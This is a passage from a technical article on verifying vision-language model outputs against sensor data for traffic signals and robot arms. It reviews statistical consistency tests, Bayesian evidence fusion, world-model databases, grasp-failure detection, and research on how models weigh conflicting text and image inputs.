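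Moving the camera, or placing the marked point at a loop the camera can see, makes the regions match. Quantities measured over an interval need similar care, because four arrivals in 30 seconds neither confirm nor refute a claim that four cars are present in one frame.

Timing errors can be just as large. Suppose a frame taken at 08:15:30 shows a car 40 metres from the stop line, and the VLM takes two seconds to describe it. At 13.9 m/s the car moves about 28 metres in that time, so the radar puts it at 12 metres when the claim arrives, though each figure is correct for its own time. The program should keep a short history of the sensor state and compare the claim with the radar reading from 08:15:30. Even if the two agree, the controller must still act on the current reading, because the car has moved since the frame was taken.

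This works only if the camera and the radar share a clock. At that speed, an offset of half a second produces an apparent error of seven metres. Smaller timing errors can be included in the uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.1 seconds in the relative timing contributes 1.4 metres, and combining this with a radar uncertainty of 0.5 metres gives $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.5$ metres.

### How large a disagreement matters

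Two estimates of the same number will rarely match exactly. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of difference that the errors of both sources would normally produce:

$$z = \frac{|m_v - m_s|}{\sqrt{s_v^2 + s_s^2}}$$

Here $m_v$ is the VLM's estimate, $m_s$ is the measurement, and $s_v$ and $s_s$ are their standard deviations. The designer estimates $s_v$ from local tests with similar counts and lighting, and subtracts any known bias from $m_v$ before comparing it with $m_s$.

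Suppose the loops count nine vehicles with a standard deviation of 1, and the VLM's counts have a standard deviation of 2. The denominator of $z$ is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. If the VLM reports six vehicles, $z$ is 3/2.24, or about 1.3. If it reports three, $z$ is 6/2.24, or about 2.7. With a cutoff of 2, the program accepts the count of six and rejects the count of three.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two sources that are working properly will exceed a cutoff of 2 about 5% of the time. With a description every ten seconds, that is about 16 false rejections per hour for each lane. Raising the cutoff to 3 reduces that to one an hour, but the program would then accept the count of three. Requiring several rejections in a row is often a better compromise, although successive frames of the same queue tend to produce the same mistake.

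A count of six passes the test but may still be wrong. With these uncertainties, any difference below about 4.5 vehicles passes, including a count of five, which would shorten the queue's green by eight seconds under the earlier rule of two seconds per car. The controller therefore still uses the loops' count of nine. The test is mainly useful for detecting faults. A rejection means that something is wrong with the model, the camera, the loops or the matching, but doesn't show which. If the loop total is always higher during a long run of rejections, the exit loop may have been missing cars.

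The test also becomes easier to pass as the sources become less reliable. If $s_v$ were 6, $z$ would be only 1.5 when the VLM reported an empty lane and the loops counted nine cars. The program should therefore mark a claim as uncheckable when the combined uncertainty is too large for the decision. A few extremely high counts in the test set can inflate $s_v$ in this way, so the program needs a separate range check for impossible answers, such as forty cars in a lane with room for twelve.

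A low $z$ is also poor evidence when the two sources share a cause of error. If the measurement comes from a video detector on the same camera, a lorry can hide the same three cars from both the detector and the model, and their counts will agree but be wrong.

### Combining evidence about an ambulance

For a yes-or-no claim, the relevant question is how likely the claim is to be true once the model has made it. The numbers in this example are invented. An ambulance on a call is present in 0.5% of ten-second intervals. The VLM reports it 90% of the time when it is there (its sensitivity) and reports one in 5% of the intervals without an ambulance (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability of an ambulance, $A$, after a report from the VLM, $V$:

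$$P(A \mid V) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083$$

The report is therefore right only about 8% of the time, because intervals without an ambulance are so much more common. Now add a transponder with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The 8.3% becomes the starting probability for a second calculation:

$$P(A \mid V, T) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.083}{0.95 \times 0.083 + 0.001 \times 0.917} \approx 0.99$$

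The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 intervals, of which 500 contain an ambulance.

| Evidence | Intervals with an ambulance | Intervals without one | Chance of an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM reports one | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| VLM reports one, transponder signals | 427.5 | 5 | 98.9% |
| VLM reports one, transponder silent | 22.5 | 4,970 | 0.5% |
| VLM reports none, transponder signals | 47.5 | 94.5 | 33% |

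When there is no transponder signal, the probability falls back to roughly where it was before the VLM's report, but only if the 95% sensitivity applies to the vehicle in question. An ambulance from another county may not carry a compatible transponder, in which case the lack of a signal isn't evidence that the ambulance is absent.

The second calculation also assumes conditional independence, meaning that when no ambulance is on a call, a false VLM report does not make a false transponder signal more likely. An ambulance station beside the road could break this assumption, because a vehicle returning from a job looks like an ambulance to the VLM and its crew may have left the transponder on. If the transponder gave a false signal in 5% instead of 0.1% of the intervals with a false VLM report, the combined probability would drop from 99% to 63%.

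A second VLM is a worse choice of independent check, because both models may well misidentify a white van with yellow stripes. Suppose the second model has the same error rates as the first. Two reports would give a probability of 62% if the models' errors were independent, but only 12% if the second model repeated 60% of the first's false alarms. Several frames from one camera can share errors in the same way. The VLM's description also stops being independent of the transponder if the program includes the transponder's signal in the prompt, because the description may then repeat the signal.

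How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of an ambulance exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the VLM's report alone falls just short of it. If a miss is fifty times as harmful, the threshold is 2% and the report alone is enough. The controller would then interrupt traffic for about eighteen false reports an hour, and each interruption may do more harm as queues build up. Improving the evidence would take less effort than continuing to debate the ratio.

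Driving has a similar imbalance. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overlooking a road user, which could lead to disastrous decisions, from seeing one that isn't there, which makes the car slow down unnecessarily.

### VLM-DEWM: an external record for a robot planner

Robot arms raise the same issues, and a wrong claim about the present can ruin every later step. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing planner in which a VLM proposes actions while a separate "dynamic external world model" keeps track of the workspace. This world model is a database that stores each object's position and shape, relations such as "on" and "inside", the progress of the task, and the current phase of the robot's interaction, such as "holding the gear".

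For each step, the VLM must fill in a form with the proposed action, a belief about the current scene, the expected result, a confidence score and a contingency plan. The checks then run in order.

1. A program verifies that every field is present and has the right type.
2. It looks up every object named in the proposed action and the belief, and rejects the form if one of them doesn't exist in the database.
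3. It compares the belief with the stored geometry. For "A is on B", the centre of A must lie above the outline of B, and the vertical gap between them must be small.
4. After the action, it compares the expected result with the sensors. A gripper force below 5 newtons after the close command indicates a failed grasp, and after a successful pick the object's position should move with the gripper.

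If the last check fails, the database returns to its previous state and a fixed rule classifies the failure. For example, if the robot should be "holding" but is "idle", the rule gives a slip or a gripper failure as the cause. The VLM then plans the recovery.

To check whether two objects touch, Tang and colleagues use a three-dimensional version of the $z$ test. They square the distance between the objects' centres, scale it by the combined uncertainty and reject the claim if the result exceeds 7.815. Under the test's assumptions, a true contact passes 95% of the time. Tang and colleagues describe this as being 95% sure that the relation holds, but the test does not establish how often a false contact passes.

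The variance of an object's position also grows by 0.001 square metres per axis for each perception cycle in which the robot doesn't observe it. After ten cycles the standard deviation is at least 10 centimetres, so the test would accept two objects as touching when their centres were 28 centimetres apart. The system reduces this risk by requiring the robot to observe an object again before manipulating it.

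The database also depends partly on the VLM. The model chooses which objects the perception system looks for and rates each observation as high, medium, low or bad. The rating sets the new observation's weight, from 1 for "high" to 0.01 for "bad". If the VLM wrongly rates a good observation as bad, the stored value barely changes, and the program then checks the VLM's next claim against it. Errors in the perception system cause similar problems. If it merges two red cubes into one object, a true claim that there are two will fail the check.

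The researchers compared their system with two planners, SAGE and GEAR, and with VLMs that had only past images and text. SAGE keeps its memory in dialogue logs, while GEAR uses a knowledge graph that it doesn't update when objects move. All the systems in this table used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | VLM-DEWM | SAGE | GEAR | VLM with images and text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated assembly, 50 trials | 94% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
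| Questions about a simulated town | 94% | 52% | 74% | not given |
| Real arm with induced failures, 60 trials | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The town test also measured how accurately each system tracked objects that were out of view. VLM-DEWM scored 93% and SAGE 56%.

In the real-arm test, the robot had to pick up a gear and insert it into a shaft. The researchers made the gripper slip during transport, so the gear fell onto the table. An image of an empty gripper is consistent with the robot having placed the gear, dropped it or never picked it up. The image-only models consistently treated the dropped gear as placed and moved on to the next step. VLM-DEWM had a record that the robot should be holding the gear, so it detected the mismatch and searched for the gear.

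### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison is fair in some respects. All the systems received the same library of part shapes and grasps, and the main comparison used one underlying VLM. But the image-only models had no gripper reading and no record of what the robot was holding, so the slip test mainly shows that a planner without this information cannot recover it from a picture. A stronger comparison would have added one line to their prompt giving the expected and measured gripper states. In the assembly test, the image-only models also produced their whole plan in a single call, while VLM-DEWM averaged 75 calls.

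In both simulated tests, the researchers supplied perfect object outlines and true positions, so the 94% scores measure how well the system plans and keeps records. They don't show how well it would work with a camera that misses objects.

The 95% on the real arm is the success rate over all 60 trials, three of which failed, although the abstract gives it as the recovery rate. Only 20 trials had an induced failure, and the system diagnosed 17 of these, 6 immediately and 11 after further rounds. If the three failed trials were the three undiagnosed cases, the system recovered from 85% of the induced failures. If the baselines faced the same mix of trials, they also failed all 40 without an induced failure, which their trouble with slips doesn't explain.

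The most useful comparison is between the system with its full database, which succeeded in 19 of 20 real-arm trials, and the system without the record of the robot's interaction phase, which succeeded in 11 of 20. In the second set of trials, the researchers counted six slips and three perception errors, which together equal the number of failures. Both versions used the same VLM and were otherwise given the same memory, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that recording what the robot should be holding helps it recover. It provides little evidence about whether the robot needs such an elaborate database to do so.

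Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is too slow for tasks that need reflexes, such as catching a rolling ball, because the scene may change before the checks finish.

### Robots that carry on after a failed grasp

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) make a similar mistake without stating a claim. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "state hallucination" for a robot that continues as if it had reached a state that it hasn't. The paper distinguishes three cases: closing the gripper on empty air, moving an empty closed gripper to the destination, and opening an empty gripper there.

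They found this behaviour in 70% of attempts by OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA, on simulated tasks with changes in lighting and background. In 38% of attempts, the robot carried nothing to the destination. A newer policy, π0.5, hallucinated in 40% of attempts on a different set of simulated kitchen tasks.

To reduce these failures, they identified internal features that were active during them and trained the policy to suppress those features. The rate of these failures fell from 70% to 44% for OpenVLA and from 40% to 23% for π0.5. The share of attempts that succeeded without any hallucination rose from 16% to 52% for OpenVLA and from 39% to 52% for π0.5. This is a large improvement, but a policy that acts on a false state in 44% of attempts still needs an external check.

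The robot's own readings can show that a grasp has failed. Wu, Guan and Yang (2026), in *ACiT*, observe that after a failed grasp the gripper closes to its limit and the arm doesn't take the expected load, while the camera still shows the cube in the workspace. Their policy makes a prediction from recent joint history and uses the image to adjust it. On a real robot, the policy backed off after a failed grasp and tried again, while the other policies kept searching in place. The researchers base this only on the rollouts they inspected, and they give no recovery rate.

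*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment comparing a policy trained with the robot's own state as an input to one trained without it. The researchers then restarted the simulation from moments at which the policy without this input had failed. The policy with the input recovered 94.4% of these cases when restarted just before the grasp and 91.7% when restarted at the grasp. The other policy recovered only 5.6%.

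However, adding proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position and movement, does not always help. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports that policies using both images and proprioception performed 15.8% worse than policies using images alone. During training, the combined policies came to rely on the simpler proprioceptive signals, and vision had too little effect when the robot needed to change its motion.

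Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the type of sensor reading. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoRe* that the arm's pose can itself make a robot carry on after a failed grasp. In successful demonstrations, a raised arm is usually carrying something, so a policy may treat that position as a cue to continue. Contact force, by contrast, depends directly on whether the gripper is holding an object. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the movement of the end of the arm to adjust a VLA's internal processing, which improved average success by 4.0 percentage points, but it doesn't check whether the gripper is holding anything.

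Peng and colleagues trained separate policies for grasping, transporting and retrying, and let a simple controller choose between them. During transport, it declares a failed grasp at time $t$ when

$$u_t = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_t \le \epsilon$$

where $u_t = 1$ means that the grasp command is on, $\rho_t$ is the measured force after a correction for the arm's own acceleration, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold just above the readings of an empty gripper. The controller then starts the retry policy, and it returns to transport when contact resumes.

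On a real arm with a suction gripper, this system raised the average success rate of one VLA from 26.7% to 51.7% and that of π0.5 from 48.3% to 70.0%. Part of the gain came from the separate training, so the simulated tests that removed parts of the system are more informative about the sensor. The controller recognizes a failure by comparing the state expected from the grasp command with the actual state shown by the force. In simulation, the full system succeeded 87.6% of the time. Success fell to 74.3% when the controller used only the command, and to 80.1% when it used only the force, because it could then no longer distinguish a dropped object from one that the robot had deliberately released.

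A much simpler rule can also work. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the winning team in a robotics competition, describes a program that fully opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the training data. This rule alone roughly doubled the success rate in selected tasks where failed grasps were common. It would have been a useful baseline to compare VLM-DEWM against.

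Gripper checks also have limits. The force-based controller of Peng and colleagues cannot help if the robot never touches the object. A successful grasp also does not prove that the robot has the right object or puts it in the right place. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains a VLM to control a robot, counts an object as held when the gripper fails to close fully. After training, the robot had grasped and placed an object in 88% of the attempts that failed the official check for task completion. The sensor state therefore needs separate rows for "something is in the gripper", "it is the red cube" and "it is in the tray". The gripper can be the authoritative source only for the first.

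## Giving the model measurements alongside the image

The simplest way to use a sensor state with a VLM is to write it into the prompt next to the image and let the model decide. This needs no new hardware and very little code. For the intersection at 08:15:32, the prompt could read:

```
Image: camera on the north approach, 08:15:30.
Sensor readings:
- vehicles in north lane: 7 (+/- 1), measured 08:15:31, valid
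- vehicles in east lane: 0, measured 08:11:04, NOT VALID
- mean speed, south approach: 46 km/h (+/- 3), 08:15:00-08:15:30, valid
If the image and a valid reading disagree, use the reading.
Which approach should get green next? Answer NORTH or EAST.
```

The sensor table and the instruction to use the reading are both just text in the prompt, so they don't force the model to rely on the readings over the image. The instruction makes some answers more probable, but so does a picture of four cars. A program can skip a row marked "NOT VALID", but the VLM still receives the zero in that row, which may push it towards "NORTH".

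### Do the measurements help?

Correct text can make up for a bad picture. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four open-weight VLMs questions about photographs and supplied a caption with each one. When the photograph was heavily blurred but the caption was correct, the models answered 95–97% of the questions correctly. Using a model's image-only answer whenever it differed from the answer given with the caption lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 percentage points. A loop count might similarly help when fog hides the queue, at least for questions whose answer the model can copy from the text.

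V3LMA (2025) applies the idea to driving by giving the model three-dimensional object data as text. The model then does not have to estimate distance from the image, though object data from the same camera would share that camera's errors.

To judge danger, a model must do more than copy a number. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested models on this task using 25 recordings of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles, indoors and outdoors. The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, all open-weight with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received the last 2 to 32 camera frames and had to classify the current situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the configurations, the prompt also contained odometry (the robot's record of its own motion), obstacle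 distances from LiDAR (a laser range scanner) and an estimate of how the robot could stop.

The researchers compared the two kinds of prompt 96 times, once for each combination of model, history length and metric. The readings significantly improved results in 7 comparisons, significantly worsened them in 8, and made no significant difference in the other 81.

All seven improvements occurred with InternVL, at history lengths where it already performed poorly. With 18 frames, adding sensor readings raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 53.3%. With two frames and no readings, its accuracy was 66.1%, so using fewer frames would have helped more than adding readings.

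Even 66% is a poor result, because a program that always answered "safe" would score 71.6% (24,996 of the 34,912 recorded frames are safe). Neither InternVL nor LLaVA-OneVision reached that score in any configuration. Qwen peaked at 73.4% with images alone and 72.8% with the readings.

Accuracy doesn't show how a model does on the rarer classes, so Farooq and colleagues also used macro-F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are right, and macro-F1 averages it over the three classes. For Qwen with 32 frames, adding the readings raised macro-F1 from 40.9% to 44.9%. The gain came largely from potentially unsafe situations, of which the model found 50.4% with the readings and 30.9% without them. This is the most encouraging result for the design, although the gain was not significant in a recording-by-recording comparison.

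No configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. A model that called such a frame "potentially unsafe" would still have given a warning, so the figure overstates the danger somewhat. But two-thirds of the unsafe frames came from a TIAGo robot, and the researchers had labelled those frames unsafe because its front laser scan showed something closer than 0.35 metres. The prompts with readings included an obstacle distance, so a program that compared this distance with 0.35 metres could probably have found most of the TIAGo cases.

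The researchers withheld that threshold from the models to avoid giving away the labelling rule. The models had to work out where "extreme proximity" begins, so it would be wrong to conclude that they ignored the readings. But if an engineer knows the limit, writing it into the code is much safer than relying on the model to infer it.

### Warnings and confidence

For the timing test, Farooq and colleagues treated each "potentially unsafe" answer as a warning. The latest useful warning left just enough time to react and brake, plus a margin, and the earliest came a set interval before that. Even with the longest interval, five seconds, the best configuration (InternVL with two frames and no readings) gave well-timed warnings for only 19 of 86 unsafe events. It warned too early for 49 and too late for 11, and missed 7.

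Adding the readings to that configuration lowered the number of well-timed warnings to 17. At the three other history lengths where the researchers timed InternVL's warnings both with and without readings, adding the readings raised the number by two or three. These changes are small relative to the total of 86 events.

Two configurations, one with readings and one without, gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. This result is much less impressive than it sounds because the measure counts only events that did turn unsafe. A model that warned all the time would get a perfect score.

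The effect on confidence was mixed as well. With images alone and 26 to 32 frames, InternVL tended to assign higher probabilities to its answers when it was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was about −0.5. Adding the readings changed this to a weak positive correlation of around 0.1. For Qwen with two frames, the readings weakened a useful correlation from 0.29 to 0.19.

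The researchers also ranked the models by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With images alone, Qwen was significantly better than both other models at 13 of the 16 history lengths. With the readings added, no model beat both others at any length. An engineer who chose Qwen for its calibration on images would therefore have to test it again after adding the readings.

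### Text that contradicts the picture

The recordings contained no deliberate conflicts between the camera and the other sensors. Most experiments on conflicting inputs pair photographs with false text. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten 2024-era VLMs on questions about images, each with a passage that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. Each prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

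Deng and colleagues looked at cases in which a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone. They then gave the model both and, among the answers that matched one of the two earlier ones, computed the share that matched the text-only answer. When the text was false and the images were everyday photographs, this share ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. GPT-4o's share was 27% on these photographs and 49% on mathematical problems with figures. They called the general tendency to favor text over images "blind faith in text".

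A model that follows text simply because it is text will follow a traffic engineer's sensor readings when they are supplied as text, including readings from a broken loop detector. This preference for text may therefore help only when the sensors are working.

Instructions had only a small effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%. Putting the text before the image increased Phi-3.5's preference for text. The last two lines of the example prompt therefore offer little protection, and moving the table above the image could change the decision.

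Training had a much larger effect. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples with correct, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 50.8% to 82.7%, but its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.8% to 87.0%. Someone who trains a model to disregard readings from failed sensors should therefore check that it still uses accurate readings.

### How the two sources combine

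A vision-language model may follow the text because it gives text too much weight, or because the text provides stronger evidence. A passage can state an answer that the model would otherwise have to work out from pixels. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, built a model that separates these two explanations.

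They measure preference in log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. Zero means no preference, a positive number favours the text and a negative number favours the image. Their rule is

$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

- $s_J$ is the preference when the model has both the text and the image.
- $\pi_0$ is the preference when it has only the question.
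- $e_T$ is the change in preference when the researchers add only the text.
- $e_V$ is the change when they add only the image.
- $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights of the two sources, which stay the same for a given model and dataset.

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If the text and the image are independent sources of evidence about the answer, their effects on the log-odds add. For a well-calibrated observer, both weights equal 1, so each source has the same effect in combination as it has alone. "Biased" in the title refers to weights that differ from 1.

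In an invented example of the rule applied to the intersection, the sensor table lists seven cars and the picture seems to show four. The text weight is 0.6, the image weight is 1 and $\pi_0$ is 0.

| View from the camera | $e_T$ | $e_V$ | $s_J$ | Chance of "seven" rather than "four" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 4 | −2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Dusk | 4 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 87% |
| Sharp view of four cars, three hidden | 4 | −5 | −2.6 | 7% |

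The loops are equally accurate in all three rows. The model follows the measurement at dusk but follows the image when it is sharp, even though the sharp image is missing three cars. In the first row, the model also follows the text, despite giving more weight to the image, because the evidence in the text is twice as strong.

Barua and colleagues tested the rule in four open-weight models on 2,765 conflicts, blurring images and replacing some of the words in passages. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the cases where both were. The predictions explained 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that always follows the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to blend the two sources. The weights also worked without refitting for new kinds of damage, such as blacked-out parts of the image.

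On undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, which could account for much of the "blind faith". Deng and colleagues had suggested instead that it arises because VLMs train on far more pure text than text with images. Both explanations can be right, because training could affect how well a model extracts evidence from images and how it weights that evidence.

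### Comparison with an ideal observer

Basavaraj and Chandel asked how far models depart from the well-calibrated case, which they call the ideal observer. They used a similar additive rule with the prior subtracted, and fitted its image and text weights for four other open-weight models. Image weights ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 and text weights from 0.61 to 0.78, all below the ideal observer's weight of 1, so each source influenced the models less when combined with the other than it did alone.

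The next table shows both sets of results. A ratio above 1 means the model gives more weight to text than to images, relative to the evidence it gets from each.

| Model | Text weight divided by image weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 1.32 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 1.23 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.06–1.45 | Barua and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96–1.27 | Barua and colleagues |
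| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.94 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.68 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | Barua and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.56–0.68 | Barua and colleagues |

The ranges cover three datasets. The two papers measured preference in slightly different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The spread is still wide enough that replacing one VLM with another could reverse which source the model follows in a close conflict, even with the same prompt.

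All four models that Basavaraj and Chandel tested answered 92–94% of questions correctly when the caption was correct. When the caption was false, they changed many of these correct answers to match it: 35% for InternVL3, 48% for Qwen2-VL, 62% for LLaVA-1.6 and 71% for LLaVA-Interleave. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer proprietary model, changed 34% of its correct answers on a smaller set of 500 questions.

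Some apparent reliance on text had another cause. The researchers paired each conflict with its reverse, such as an image of a cat captioned "dog" and an image of a dog captioned "cat". In 28–41% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, so it followed neither source consistently. Counting tests carry a similar risk, since GPT-5.4 and LLaVA-Video gave certain numbers more often in the video tests by Chapus and colleagues. If a conflict test never swaps the two numbers, a model's tendency to give one of them could be mistaken for reliance on the sensors.

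The ideal observer is a limited standard for control. It takes the model's own reading of the image as given, so a model that confidently overlooks three hidden cars could weight its evidence perfectly and still be wrong. An engineer has better information. If the loops report seven vehicles with a standard deviation of 1, and local tests give the VLM's count of four a standard deviation of 2, weighting each number by the inverse of its variance gives

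$$\frac{7/1^2 + 4/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 6.4$$

The formula assumes unbiased, independent errors, and hidden cars introduce bias. But a program can apply it exactly, using weights calculated from measured errors. The weight a VLM gives each input comes from its training, and writing "+/- 1" in the prompt doesn't set it.

### Reliance changes with the task

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, tested whether models rely less on a source as it becomes harder to read. In one experiment, they paired a picture of an arithmetic problem with the text of a different problem. In another, they paired a chart with a written report that gave a different answer to the same question. They then either blurred the picture in steps and left the text clean, or garbled the text and left the picture clean.

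For six open-weight models, preference was measured as the difference in average log-probability per token between the two answers. A change of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two per-token probabilities by about 2.7. On the main arithmetic set, garbling the text changed Idefics3's preference by 4.8, while blurring the image changed it by only 0.75. On the charts, garbling the report changed it by 4.5, while blurring the chart changed it by 7.4.

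The other models showed a smaller version of the same reversal. Five of the six shifted more when the researchers degraded the text in the arithmetic task, and all six shifted more when they degraded the image in the chart task. The pattern held after adjusting for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy on its own, and when plain pictures of tables replaced the charts.

Two proprietary models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly followed the chart until its quality became quite poor. With light blur, among answers that matched either the chart or the report, only 3.5% of GPT-5.6-Luna's and 14.4% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's matched the report.

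This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to follow text uncritically. It also differs greatly from the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the false caption's answer 33.8% of the time. The prompts may explain part of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues told the models that the two sources conflicted and that neither had priority, while Basavaraj and Chandel listed the captions as retrieved documents without comment. The questions and model versions also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

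The additive rule can allow for the task reversal, because Barua and colleagues fit separate weights for each dataset, so reliance can vary with the task. In the arithmetic experiment, the two sources also contained different problems, so the model had to choose which problem to solve as well as which answer to believe. The chart experiment is a closer match for a sensor table, because both sources address one question. The remaining disagreement is over whether an engineer can measure a model once and predict its behaviour on other tasks. Stable weights would make this possible, but the reversal implies that the engineer has to measure the model on their own task.

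### Heads that route the answer

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, looked for the parts of a model that resolve conflicts between an image and text. They gave four VLMs images with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were worse at reporting the caption than the image, while Qwen2.5-VL did poorly at reporting the image on two datasets of tiny pictures.

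Linear probes like those in the counting studies could still recover both the image's label and the caption's label from the models' internal activations, and could detect whether the two agreed, with accuracy close to 100% in the last layers.

The researchers then examined Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads, small units that move information between token positions. They scaled the output of one head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10 to see how the answers changed. When amplified, some heads always promoted the image's answer and others always promoted the caption's. A third group, which they call router heads, promoted the answer from whichever source the question asked about. Amplifying one router head tenfold improved answers on most of the other datasets as well, for questions about either the image or the caption.

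An engineer with access to the weights could therefore try to make a model obey "use the reading" more reliably. But a router head responds to the request regardless of which source is right. If the prompt asks for the loop count and the loop has failed, strengthening the head makes the model more likely to report the wrong number. The engineer would also have to find the heads again for every new model.

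The probe that detects disagreement may be more useful, because it could raise an alarm whenever the table and the picture seem to conflict inside the model. Hua and colleagues showed this for ordinary objects with captions that named something else entirely, which is much easier to detect than a difference between seven cars and six.

### From captions to sensor tables

The percentages in these experiments do not transfer to a live intersection. Most of the models were small, the conflicts were staged, and the text was written as sentences rather than rows with units and times. In the tests by Deng and colleagues and by Basavaraj and Chandel, the false claim was always in the text, so following the text was an error. A sensor table, however, is usually right, and the model's reading of the picture is less reliable.

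A faulty sensor reading can also look normal, unlike the garbled words and blurred pictures in these experiments, which the models tended to shift away from. A loop stuck at zero, for example, produces a legible zero, and only the validity flag or the age of the reading can reveal the fault. The closest these experiments came to such a flag was the general warning in Deng and colleagues' prompts, which did not stop the models from relying heavily on false text.

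The prompt should contain only the latest valid value unless the decision needs the trend, because past readings may mislead the model. Basavaraj and Chandel added captions that differed from the correct one only in the crucial word. One such caption lowered accuracy from 92–94% to 70–81%, and twenty lowered it to 20–49%. A list of old counts for the north lane is a milder case because each count has its own time, but it still gives the model several plausible numbers for one lane.

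The finding that no source always takes precedence does carry over. Which source the answer followed varied with the model, the task, the wording, the order of the inputs and the quality of the image. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a table of measurements in the prompt over the image, even if it did so in every demonstration.

### Advice, reports and actions

Giving the model measurements alongside the image is acceptable when a person makes the decision and can see the measurements. For example, an operator might read in the VLM's output that the north queue is unusually long and that a lorry seems to be blocking the lane. Software should show the measured numbers beside this text, taking them directly from the sensor state so that a miscopied count is obvious. The operator also needs to see which readings are invalid.

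Comparing answers with and without the table can support such a report. Basavaraj and Chandel tried this check with captions. When the caption was false, switching to the image-only answer raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points. When the caption was correct and the image badly blurred, the same switch caused the large losses described earlier. So a changed answer is a reason to alert somebody, but it doesn't show which source to believe.

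Before the model's answer can change a signal or move a robot, a program outside the model has to enforce what a prompt cannot guarantee. The program should remove invalid and expired readings before they reach the prompt and apply every known numerical limit itself. It should then check the proposed action against the current sensor state, and be able to reject the action and use a predefined fallback instead. Developers also have to test the actual system with images and measurements that disagree, to find out which input its decisions follow.

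The model should also have to beat a fixed rule that uses only the sensor table. In the robot recordings, most configurations were less accurate than always answering "safe". If the rule performs as well as the VLM, there is no reason to let the VLM decide.

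## Letting the model choose the mode while another controller acts

A VLM can also influence a machine without proposing actions. In this design, its description goes to a mode selector, which chooses which controller acts but issues no actions itself. For example, one controller might run a traffic signal in ordinary conditions while another takes over for an ambulance.

VLMLight, the traffic-signal system that Wang and colleagues tested in simulation, works this way. It goes through the following steps before every decision.

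1. The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives an image from each approach. It describes the congestion there and any ambulance, police car or fire engine.
2. A language model receives the descriptions and chooses between a routine branch and an emergency branch.
3. In the routine branch, a learned policy picks the next phase from traffic measurements.
4. In the emergency branch, a language model regroups the descriptions by signal phase, using a fixed table of the lanes that each phase serves. A second step picks a phase, and a third checks that the signal may currently switch to it.
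5. If repeated checks produce no allowed phase, the learned policy picks one instead.

The routine policy covers up to 12 movements, such as the left turn from the north. For each movement, it receives the average flow, the maximum and average occupancy, the direction of travel, the number of lanes, whether the light is green, and whether the green has lasted the minimum time. These seven numbers per movement over five time steps make an input of 420 numbers. None of them comes from the VLM, so if the VLM describes four waiting cars when there are seven, the policy's input doesn't change.

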